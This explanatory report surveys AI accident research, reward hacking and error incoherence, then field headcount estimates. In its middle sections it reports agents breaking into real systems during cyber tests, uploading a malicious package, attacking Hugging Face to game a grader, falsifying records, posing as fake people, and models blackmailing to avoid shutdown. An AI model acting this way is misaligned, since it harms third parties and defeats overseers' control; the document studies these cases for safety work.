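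The counts also combine failures with deliberate harm, which makes up about half of reported incidents. Yampolskiy's prediction covered both, so the totals fit what he expected about frequency. They don't measure severity, because a rude chatbot and a fatal crash each count as one incident.

### The accident problems of 2016

Amodei and colleagues wanted to study accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed systems, without arguing about superintelligent machines. Accidents can happen when a designer gives the system the wrong objective, or one that is impractical to check often. They can also happen when the objective is right but the system learns the wrong behaviour from poor or limited experience. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, but all five of their problems have a counterpart in today's language-model agents.

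Side effects arise when the objective covers one thing and ignores the rest. If the designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything a robot might break. A general penalty for changing the room would make the robot try to stop other people from changing anything. Amodei and colleagues considered comparing the robot's effects with what would happen if it did nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is holding a heavy box.

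A software agent may do damage by changing a setting on somebody else's computer. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a security exercise in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside organisation's machine and changed the machine's settings to make its own access easier.

The same exercise had gone wrong earlier, when Claude assigned a network address that was already in use to the machine it was supposed to attack. This broke the machine and made the task impossible. The failure was an example of unsafe exploration. A system that learns by trying things has to try some that don't work, and a few of these do lasting damage. The cleaning robot, for example, should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.

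A system's safe behaviour can become harmful when conditions change. For example, a cleaning method that is safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory. Language models have the same weakness, though it is less visible. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of common sense when the questions were in a regional dialect. The change is larger for an agent that has been trained only on simulated networks and is then used on a real one.

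Supervision is weak when checking the work properly takes too long. The owner of the office could spend hours inspecting every corner, but in practice checks only for visible dirt, so the robot can do well by hiding it. Anthropic faced this problem when it looked for more cases like the one in January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search through roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged ones. The search found no new cases of similar severity, but this result depends on how well one version of Claude can judge another.

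### Reward hacking

The remaining problem, reward hacking, most clearly worsens as systems become more capable. Amodei and colleagues imagined a designer who notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, so rewards it for using bleach.

Suppose a building has 48 rooms and a store cupboard holding 20 litres of bleach. Cleaning one room takes ten minutes and 100 millilitres, so the whole building takes an eight-hour shift and 4.8 litres. The table compares three ways the robot could spend the shift under three scoring rules. The first rule gives one point for every 100 millilitres of bleach used. The second limits that score to 48 points. The third adds a camera and gives either the points for bleach or the number of rooms that look clean, whichever is lower.

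| What the robot does | Rooms cleaned | Bleach only | Bleach, up to 48 points | Lower of bleach and camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans all day | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Pours all 20 litres down the drain | 0 | 200 | 48 | 0 |
| Covers every mess with a sheet and pours away 4.8 litres | 0 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

Under the first rule, the robot scores more than four times as much for wasting the bleach as for a day of cleaning. The limit removes this advantage but gives the robot no reason to prefer cleaning. With the camera, pouring bleach down the drain is no longer enough, but a robot that has learned to cover messes with sheets can satisfy both measures without cleaning anything.

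A robot that can only mop would never reveal the flaw in measuring cleanliness by bleach use, because it cleans more when it uses more bleach. The measure fails once a robot is capable enough to find another way to use bleach. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Amodei and colleagues found real examples from well before language models. In one experiment, a program that evolved electronic circuits had to produce one that kept time. It produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. The defences they proposed included using several different rewards at once and planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that alert the designers if the system exploits them. They warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognise a trip wire and avoid it.

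Language-model agents can do something similar when they write software. Developers often score an agent by whether its program passes automatic tests, and the agent can pass by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Some experiments suggest that a model that learns such tricks may begin to misbehave in other ways.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The bleach robot fails in the same way every day, because it has found something that works. Other failures look random, and a second attempt at the same task may go well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind will dominate as models improve. Several of them work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

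Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence:

Error-incoherence = Variance ÷ Error

Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors across a set of questions. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

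The invented models in the next table answer a question with four options, of which A is correct. Each answer becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the others. The calculation then measures the squared distance from each list to the correct list and to the average of the model's lists. This is one of three versions of the split in the paper.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
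|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 50% |
| A 70% of the time, B, C and D 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 80% |
| A 95% of the time, B 5% | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 95% |

The third model is much better than the first but also much more incoherent, because incoherence measures the kind of error, not the amount.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would behave in safety-related situations, such as being disconnected.

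In all of these settings, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty alone might have explained this. To check, the team split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more incoherent.

The effect of model size was less regular. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on every group of general-knowledge questions. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, so the result may not carry over to the much larger leading systems.

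In a simpler experiment with a clearer result, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. Larger models came closer to that point, but bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. This means the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long path there reliably.

Combining several attempts can make a model's answers more consistent. When the team averaged answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. This works for exam questions but often not for actions, because an action can do damage before it can be combined with other attempts. In July 2025, for example, an AI coding tool deleted a software company's database.

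Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is a reasonable reading for the kinds of task they tested, but every task had a clear right answer, and they believe the models' training objectives matched what people wanted. They split bias into a part caused by failing to learn the training objective and a part caused by a wrong training objective. Better models should reduce the first part, along with variance, but would not reduce the second, so a capable version of the bleach robot would reliably pour bleach down the drain. For this reason, they think their results make research on reward hacking and badly chosen goals more important.

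The measure can also miss a rare but consistent harmful tendency. The model in the last row of the table gives the same wrong answer, B, in 5% of attempts, yet the formula classes 95% of its error as incoherent. If B were an act of sabotage, the model would sabotage one job in 20, always in the same way, and its errors would still look random. High incoherence is therefore weak evidence that a model has no harmful tendency.

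### Break-ins during a misconfigured test

Human and machine errors often combine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how its models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Of 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

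All six were exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other. The instructions set no limits on where the models could look, and the usual safeguards against misuse were switched off so that the tests would measure the models' full ability.

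Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage. The fictional company it had to attack shared its name with a real website, and in four runs Claude attacked the real company and took passwords and other credentials. It also got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

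Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in its exercise that mentioned a software package that did not exist. It decided to create a malicious package with that name and upload it to PyPI, a public library of Python software. This required an account and an email address, and getting the address seemed to require a phone number. Claude tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found an email provider that didn't require one and uploaded the package. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, Claude had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged.

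The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and reported no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own. The incidents required human error, since no model could have reached a real company through a properly sealed network. But those errors don't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real target while the research model stopped. All three models had received the same false assurance, so the difference must come partly from the models or from the details of each exercise. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

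The Mythos 5 run also fits poorly with the picture of long tasks ending in incoherent failure. Claude pursued a single aim, set by its testers, through a long series of obstacles. The harm came from Claude's false belief about where it was and from instructions that didn't set a boundary. One run chosen for its severity can't refute a statistical trend, but it shows that a model can cause an accident through coherent, goal-directed behaviour.

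Anthropic became more critical of its models in September, when it disclosed the January incident with Opus 4.6. SC Media reported that the company now blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" for the models' actions. In the January run, Claude tried to quit eight times after breaking its target, but the test gave it no way to. It then attacked another machine, and it considered in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning that this machine might belong to an uninvolved third party.

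Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests for about a month. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* lists the changes Anthropic then made, including stronger isolation for risky tests and software that detects unexpected internet access, blocks it and alerts a person. Most of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people interpret them. Anthropic has brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the initial agreement runs for eight weeks and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

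## What is studied when an AI system itself acts against people?

An AI system can harm people even when nobody attacks it and no part of it is broken. For example, an AI-controlled hospital pump might sedate patients because it is scored on how quiet the ward is. To study this kind of harm, researchers look for behaviour that nobody asked for. Some put a model into a staged scenario in which harming someone would help it reach a goal. Others train a small change into a model and see what else changes, or search the records of a real incident. The experiments use artificial settings, but they let researchers change one condition at a time, which is impossible with a past incident.

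Much of this work concerns scheming, in which an AI system appears to comply while covertly pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Ordinary testing could miss a scheming system, because the system would behave well whenever it expected a test.

### Staged scenarios

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 leading models, including its own, control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Nobody had told it to threaten him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

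Anthropic designed the scenario to produce blackmail. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that, by Anthropic's own account, the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Anthropic's study therefore shows that many models can turn to blackmail without being instructed to, but it does not estimate how often they would do so in ordinary work. Anthropic said it knew of no such case outside experiments.

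The models may also have believed the scenario was a test. To check this, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the scenario was real before acting. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the scenario was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was a test. Anthropic did not control which conclusion Claude reached, so the runs may have differed in other ways. If Claude's conclusion did cause the difference, a model that recognises tests will look safer in them than it is.

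The same problem limits a study of how to train models not to scheme. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, for example by failing an exam on purpose or hiding that it broke a rule. They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a short set of written principles against deception before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

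After this training, the models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer, so part of the improvement may disappear outside tests. They could notice this only because the models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

### What spreads from a small change

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no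 misaligned answers to those questions.

In a comparison group, the user in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class, and the same kind of code had almost no effect on the model's other answers. The flaws alone don't explain the change, so the model seems to have learned something from the apparent purpose of the code. The team also gave one version of the model a backdoor, so that it wrote flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared. That version's misaligned answers to other questions also appeared only with the trigger.

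*Nature* published a later version of the work in January 2026, in which the most affected model gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. Other teams have since produced the effect without using computer code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned on harmful advice about one subject, with 168 questions on other subjects. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the sports model and 34.5% for the financial model.

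How far a model's learned misbehavior spreads depends more on the task than on the subject. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models that learned to misbehave as tutors in one subject also did so in others. They misbehaved much less when the researchers gave them a different task, even in a similar subject.

A model may become misaligned even without fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight harmful examples into a model's instructions without changing its training. About a third of the model's later answers were misaligned when the examples were presented as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with about 1% when the same text was presented as documents to read. The model was apparently continuing the pattern of behaviour in the demonstrations.

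These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. A second AI model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. *Position* (2026), which asks for stronger evidence in this field, counted an answer as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The paper's team fine-tuned a model on harmless statements of aesthetic preference and collected 1,200 answers, of which 918 were coherent and 54 misaligned. That is 5.9% of the coherent answers, or 4.5% of all answers. When the team used a second harmless dataset, about scatological preferences, 4.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned. Other researchers had reported 4.0% for a model trained on malicious code, so a low rate of misaligned answers is poor evidence that a model has learned malice from its training.

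*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it "considerably more brittle" than earlier work had implied. A few good examples had seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this improvement came from a difference in length between the good and bad examples and disappeared when the team evened out the lengths.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would draw misaligned answers, which suggests that the fine-tuning examples bring out tendencies the model already had.

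The widest comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples each. The models' susceptibility varied widely and had no clear relationship to their size. Deception increased more consistently than other kinds of misbehaviour, and models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour often misbehaved in different ways. All eight also became less coherent, so some apparent malice may be damage to the model's general competence. Because computing power was limited, the team ran each of the 104 combinations only once and could not tell how much the results would vary between runs.

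### From cheating to sabotage

Betley's team supplied the bad examples on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic tested whether a model could go wrong in a similar way by learning to reward-hack, or score well without doing the task. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where cheating was possible.

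The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that no one had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Standard safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

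The most effective remedy was telling the model, in another version of the training, that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This fits the result with the security class, since in both cases the same act did less damage to the model's general behaviour when someone had permitted it.

The study is closer to normal practice than one that trains a model on harmful answers. But Anthropic told the model how to cheat and picked tasks that allowed it, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training goes wrong this way.

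### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use one specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face.

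Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release as a product. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The trouble began with faulty exercises. According to an estimate in METR's report, 30–40% of them were impossible to solve as instructed. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible exercise posted a request for help, and others replied. Within hours the agents had worked out the hidden text by other means. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer not obtained in the intended way. The agents spent the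 following days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI did not run.

On 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face to try to learn how the grader worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours beforehand took part. They reached private database records and code repositories. Most of the agents stopped suddenly early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

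METR used AI software to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their chains of thought during the hour when the most agents joined the attack. An agent could give several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
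| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR found these two motives hard to separate. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something useful.

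Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own exercise but might show the others how to cheat. One agent with much of its working time left hesitated, and the others urged it to sacrifice its exercise until it agreed. This behaviour is hard to explain as each agent maximising its own score. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations, which might explain the behaviour.

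In the transcripts that METR sampled, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents occasionally acted on ethical objections. One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email the owner of a private data set because it considered this manipulation of a real person. But across all the transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

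The agents hid their actions from software much more than from people. They often reasoned about how to avoid automatic security checks. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified in small trials to deceive the grader. METR found only weak signs that the agents tried to avoid human attention. In the clearest case, an agent gave a harmful change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description.

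METR acknowledges several limits to its investigation. There was so much material that it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. OpenAI agreed the questions with METR but chose the dates that the investigation covered. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, but METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

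### Fake identities in a British test

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

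In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source program, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the volunteers who maintained the program, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

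Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents used the accounts and materials it left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, which may partly explain the difference between the two models' rates.

AISI found no evidence of real harm. It had deliberately given all the agents internet access, so none had broken out of its test environment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, so the misconduct followed an apparently impossible task, as it did with Hugging Face. But AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the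 same in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

Scientific American reported that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI, and that Anthropic had just described break-ins during its own tests.

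### Did the systems intend it?

Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at AISI, had warned a year earlier against reading too much into such behaviour. They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had counted how often she produced meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. Funders withdrew after he published this finding.

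Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdotes in AI research. According to one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise experiments without a proper comparison. In one study, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions when instructed to, and the researchers presented this as a warning that models may hide their abilities. A simpler explanation is that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues make the same point about experiments in which a model receives conflicting orders, for example to finish its work at all costs and to let itself be switched off. These experiments have the same structure as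 one in which a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert and then informs it that another is better. Nobody would see a danger to humanity if the model wavered between the desserts.

Their last objection is to words such as "pretend" and "willing", which imply beliefs and desires. They argue that a language model can play many characters, just as an actor can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. They accept that it is hard to describe these systems without such words, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible. They also praise some of the research, including Betley's careful tests of when the effect appears.

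The usual reply is that behaviour matters whatever its cause, because malicious code does the same damage whether the system that wrote it had intentions or was playing a role. Summerfield and colleagues agree that a system able to do harm is dangerous even if it has no inclination to. But they consider it less dangerous than a system with that inclination, because people can tell a fully compliant system what to do.

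The Hugging Face attack weakens that answer. The exercise's instructions limited the agents to the specified weakness, but hundreds of them looked for ways around this rule. Over 90% of a defined group joined in, so the attack is also more than an anecdote. AISI likewise reports how many runs it examined, so readers can see that most went as planned.

Other evidence from 2026 supports the critics. METR inferred the agents' motives from their chains of thought, which do not reliably show what drives a model. In experiments that Summerfield and colleagues describe, models that had used a hint to answer a question mentioned it only 20–30% of the time. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Harmless training data can produce misaligned answers, and so can a handful of examples in the instructions. Both findings fit the view that models take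 on roles easily and have no fixed aims.

The incidents do not closely match the definition of scheming. The agents at OpenAI were mainly trying to defeat a grader and made little effort to hide from people. The agent in AISI's test deceived a stranger, apparently to complete the exercise AISI had set, and no one has shown that it concealed a goal of its own from its testers. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name suits systems that pursue what a person asked for by means that person would have forbidden.

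The agent still acted deliberately in the behavioural sense that Slattery and colleagues use, because it deceived the maintainer as part of pursuing its goal. When the maintainer's side resisted, the agent changed its story and kept going.

The cause still matters for preventing another incident. Better exercises would help if impossible ones were to blame, but if training has rewarded models for getting round obstacles, they may do the same in ordinary use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered neither question.

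## How many people work on these problems?

The three people who carried out METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack belong to a small field. Recent estimates of its size range from about 1,100 people to a few thousand. These estimates come mostly from public web pages, because the leading AI companies don't publish how many of their staff work on safety.

Most of the estimates use full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on AI safety count as one. They also cover fewer topics than ETO's count of papers. Stephen McAleese, whose figures several others have used, defined the field in 2022 as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. He left out bias in AI systems and the safety of self-driving cars. His estimate would therefore exclude a researcher who studies unfair loan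 decisions, even though ETO could count that researcher's papers.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese published his latest count in September 2025. He looked for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, and got further data from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He then read each organisation's staff page, checked LinkedIn and looked at who had produced its research. He described the resulting number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) as an intuitive guess.

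He arrived at 604 FTEs in 67 active technical organisations, which test models, study their inner workings or look for ways to make them behave as intended, among other things. Another 500 worked in 49 non-technical organisations on policy, governance and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were about 300 and 100. He posted the new count on two forums, and the second version has 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs, but both versions total about 1,100.

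The average technical organisation has nine full-time equivalent staff. The largest include Britain's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30. Many of the others are university research groups, and Yampolskiy is listed as a one-person organisation.

Government bodies are among the larger employers on the non-technical side too. McAleese estimated that there were 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, a further 25 at the AI Security Institute and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. These are an outsider's guesses at how many people at each body work on AI safety, so they may differ considerably from the official staff numbers.

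### How fast is the field growing?

McAleese plotted the number of technical FTEs for each year since 2010 and found that an exponential curve fitted best, with growth of 21% a year. Starting from 2025, that gives:

FTEs after *t* years = 604 × 1.21^*t*

Simply extending the curve would give the field about 1,570 technical FTEs in 2030 and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 years, but the curve has a flaw.

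McAleese knew how many people each organisation had in 2025 but not in earlier years, so he assumed that each had always been the same size. His table lists 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind, which began in 2010, so his graph includes 30 people there in that year. One reader recalled at most 30 people worldwide working on existential risk from AI in 2015, while the graph showed about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

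This affects the growth rate, as an invented example shows. One organisation opened in 2015 and has 41 staff today, and another opened in 2020 and has 21. The table compares McAleese's assumption with one in which each organisation started with one person and added the same number of staff every year.

| Year | Total if staff numbers never changed | Total if each organisation grew steadily |
|---|---|---|
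| 2015 | 41 | 1 |
| 2020 | 62 | 22 |
| 2025 | 62 | 62 |

The first method shows no growth after 2020, and the second shows growth of about 23% a year. Both end at the same total, so the flaw affects the growth rate but not the 2025 headcount. In 2022 McAleese assumed steady growth within each organisation and got a rate of 28% a year, so the drop to 21% in the newer model doesn't mean that the field has slowed down.

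Comparing the two headcounts directly gives growth of about 26% a year in technical FTEs, but part of that growth comes from better searching, because some of the organisations McAleese added in the second count already existed in 2022.

The non-technical figures are even harder to interpret. McAleese found that a straight line fitted them well, but he also gave a growth rate of about 30% a year. A straight line adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage must fall as the total rises. He also had some separate evidence of growth. In 2022 he found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, and by 2025 there were over 300. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so some may have relabelled work they were already doing.

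### Who the count misses

Readers soon found mistakes. Apart Research, which runs events where volunteers work on safety problems, appeared twice in the technical table, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese said he would remove the duplicate.

Others were surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese explained that he had estimated these from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had included only teams working full time on technical safety. Someone who spends two days a week making models safer and three making them faster should count as 0.4 of an FTE, but counts as zero in his table. He accepted that the labs might have many such people.

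A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, said that it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 McAleese had listed. The researcher also pointed out that the count left out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety full time but don't belong to an organisation with "AI safety" in its description. McAleese agreed that the count covered people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone working on AI safety.

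Some entries are too high. McAleese listed 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but its staff study a wide range of questions about AI, ethics and the humanities, and one of them thought perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant. His 2022 count drew similar complaints, and one reader wanted to reduce an early figure of 93 non-technical researchers to about 55.

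Another reader used McAleese's revisions to estimate the overall error. In 2022, McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his new graph showed more than 100 for that year. If he keeps finding people who have been in the field for years, he is presumably still missing some. The reader suggested that the true number was 50 to 100% higher than the current estimate, which would raise the 604 technical FTEs to between about 900 and 1,200.

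This argument is weaker than it looks because McAleese also changed his method. He now assumes that organisations were always their present size, which raises the figures for 2016 even if he finds nobody new. The omission of academics and part-time contributors is a better reason to think the total is too low, though it doesn't show by how much.

### Three methods and one average

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, had earlier tried to reduce the uncertainty by combining several methods. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, counted only direct work on the problem. He excluded people still training for it, engineers who build systems that safety researchers happen to use, and work that might help indirectly, such as preventing wars between great powers.

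Hilton's first method used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. For the second, he adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech that includes a share of academic computer science, and added relevant academic work in other subjects. For the third, he adjusted McAleese's 2022 count. For each method, he gave an average and a range that he was 90% confident contained the true number.

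| Starting point | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech's estimate | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

Hilton combined the three with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the cube root:

Technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

Governance and strategy: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

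The sum is 419, and Hilton reported about 400, with a 90% range from 200 to 1,000. An ordinary average would have given 348 technical FTEs instead of 312, because it gives more weight to a single high estimate.

Leech, who made the most effort to include universities, produced that high estimate. If his approach is right, the other two miss about half of the technical work or more. McAleese also suspected an undercount. When a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether anybody had updated the figure of 400, McAleese replied that the number of people working on safety in academia had probably grown faster than the number in new organisations.

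Hilton's estimate of 400 is higher than the 300 that 80,000 Hours had previously published. The earlier figure took three or four hours' work, and the new one took about two days. Hilton warned that the increase reflected a better method, not more researchers, but someone who compared only the published totals would think the field had grown by a third.

He tried to count support staff as well, and got an average of 770 with a range from 2 to 2,357. The range is so wide that the number is essentially unknown.

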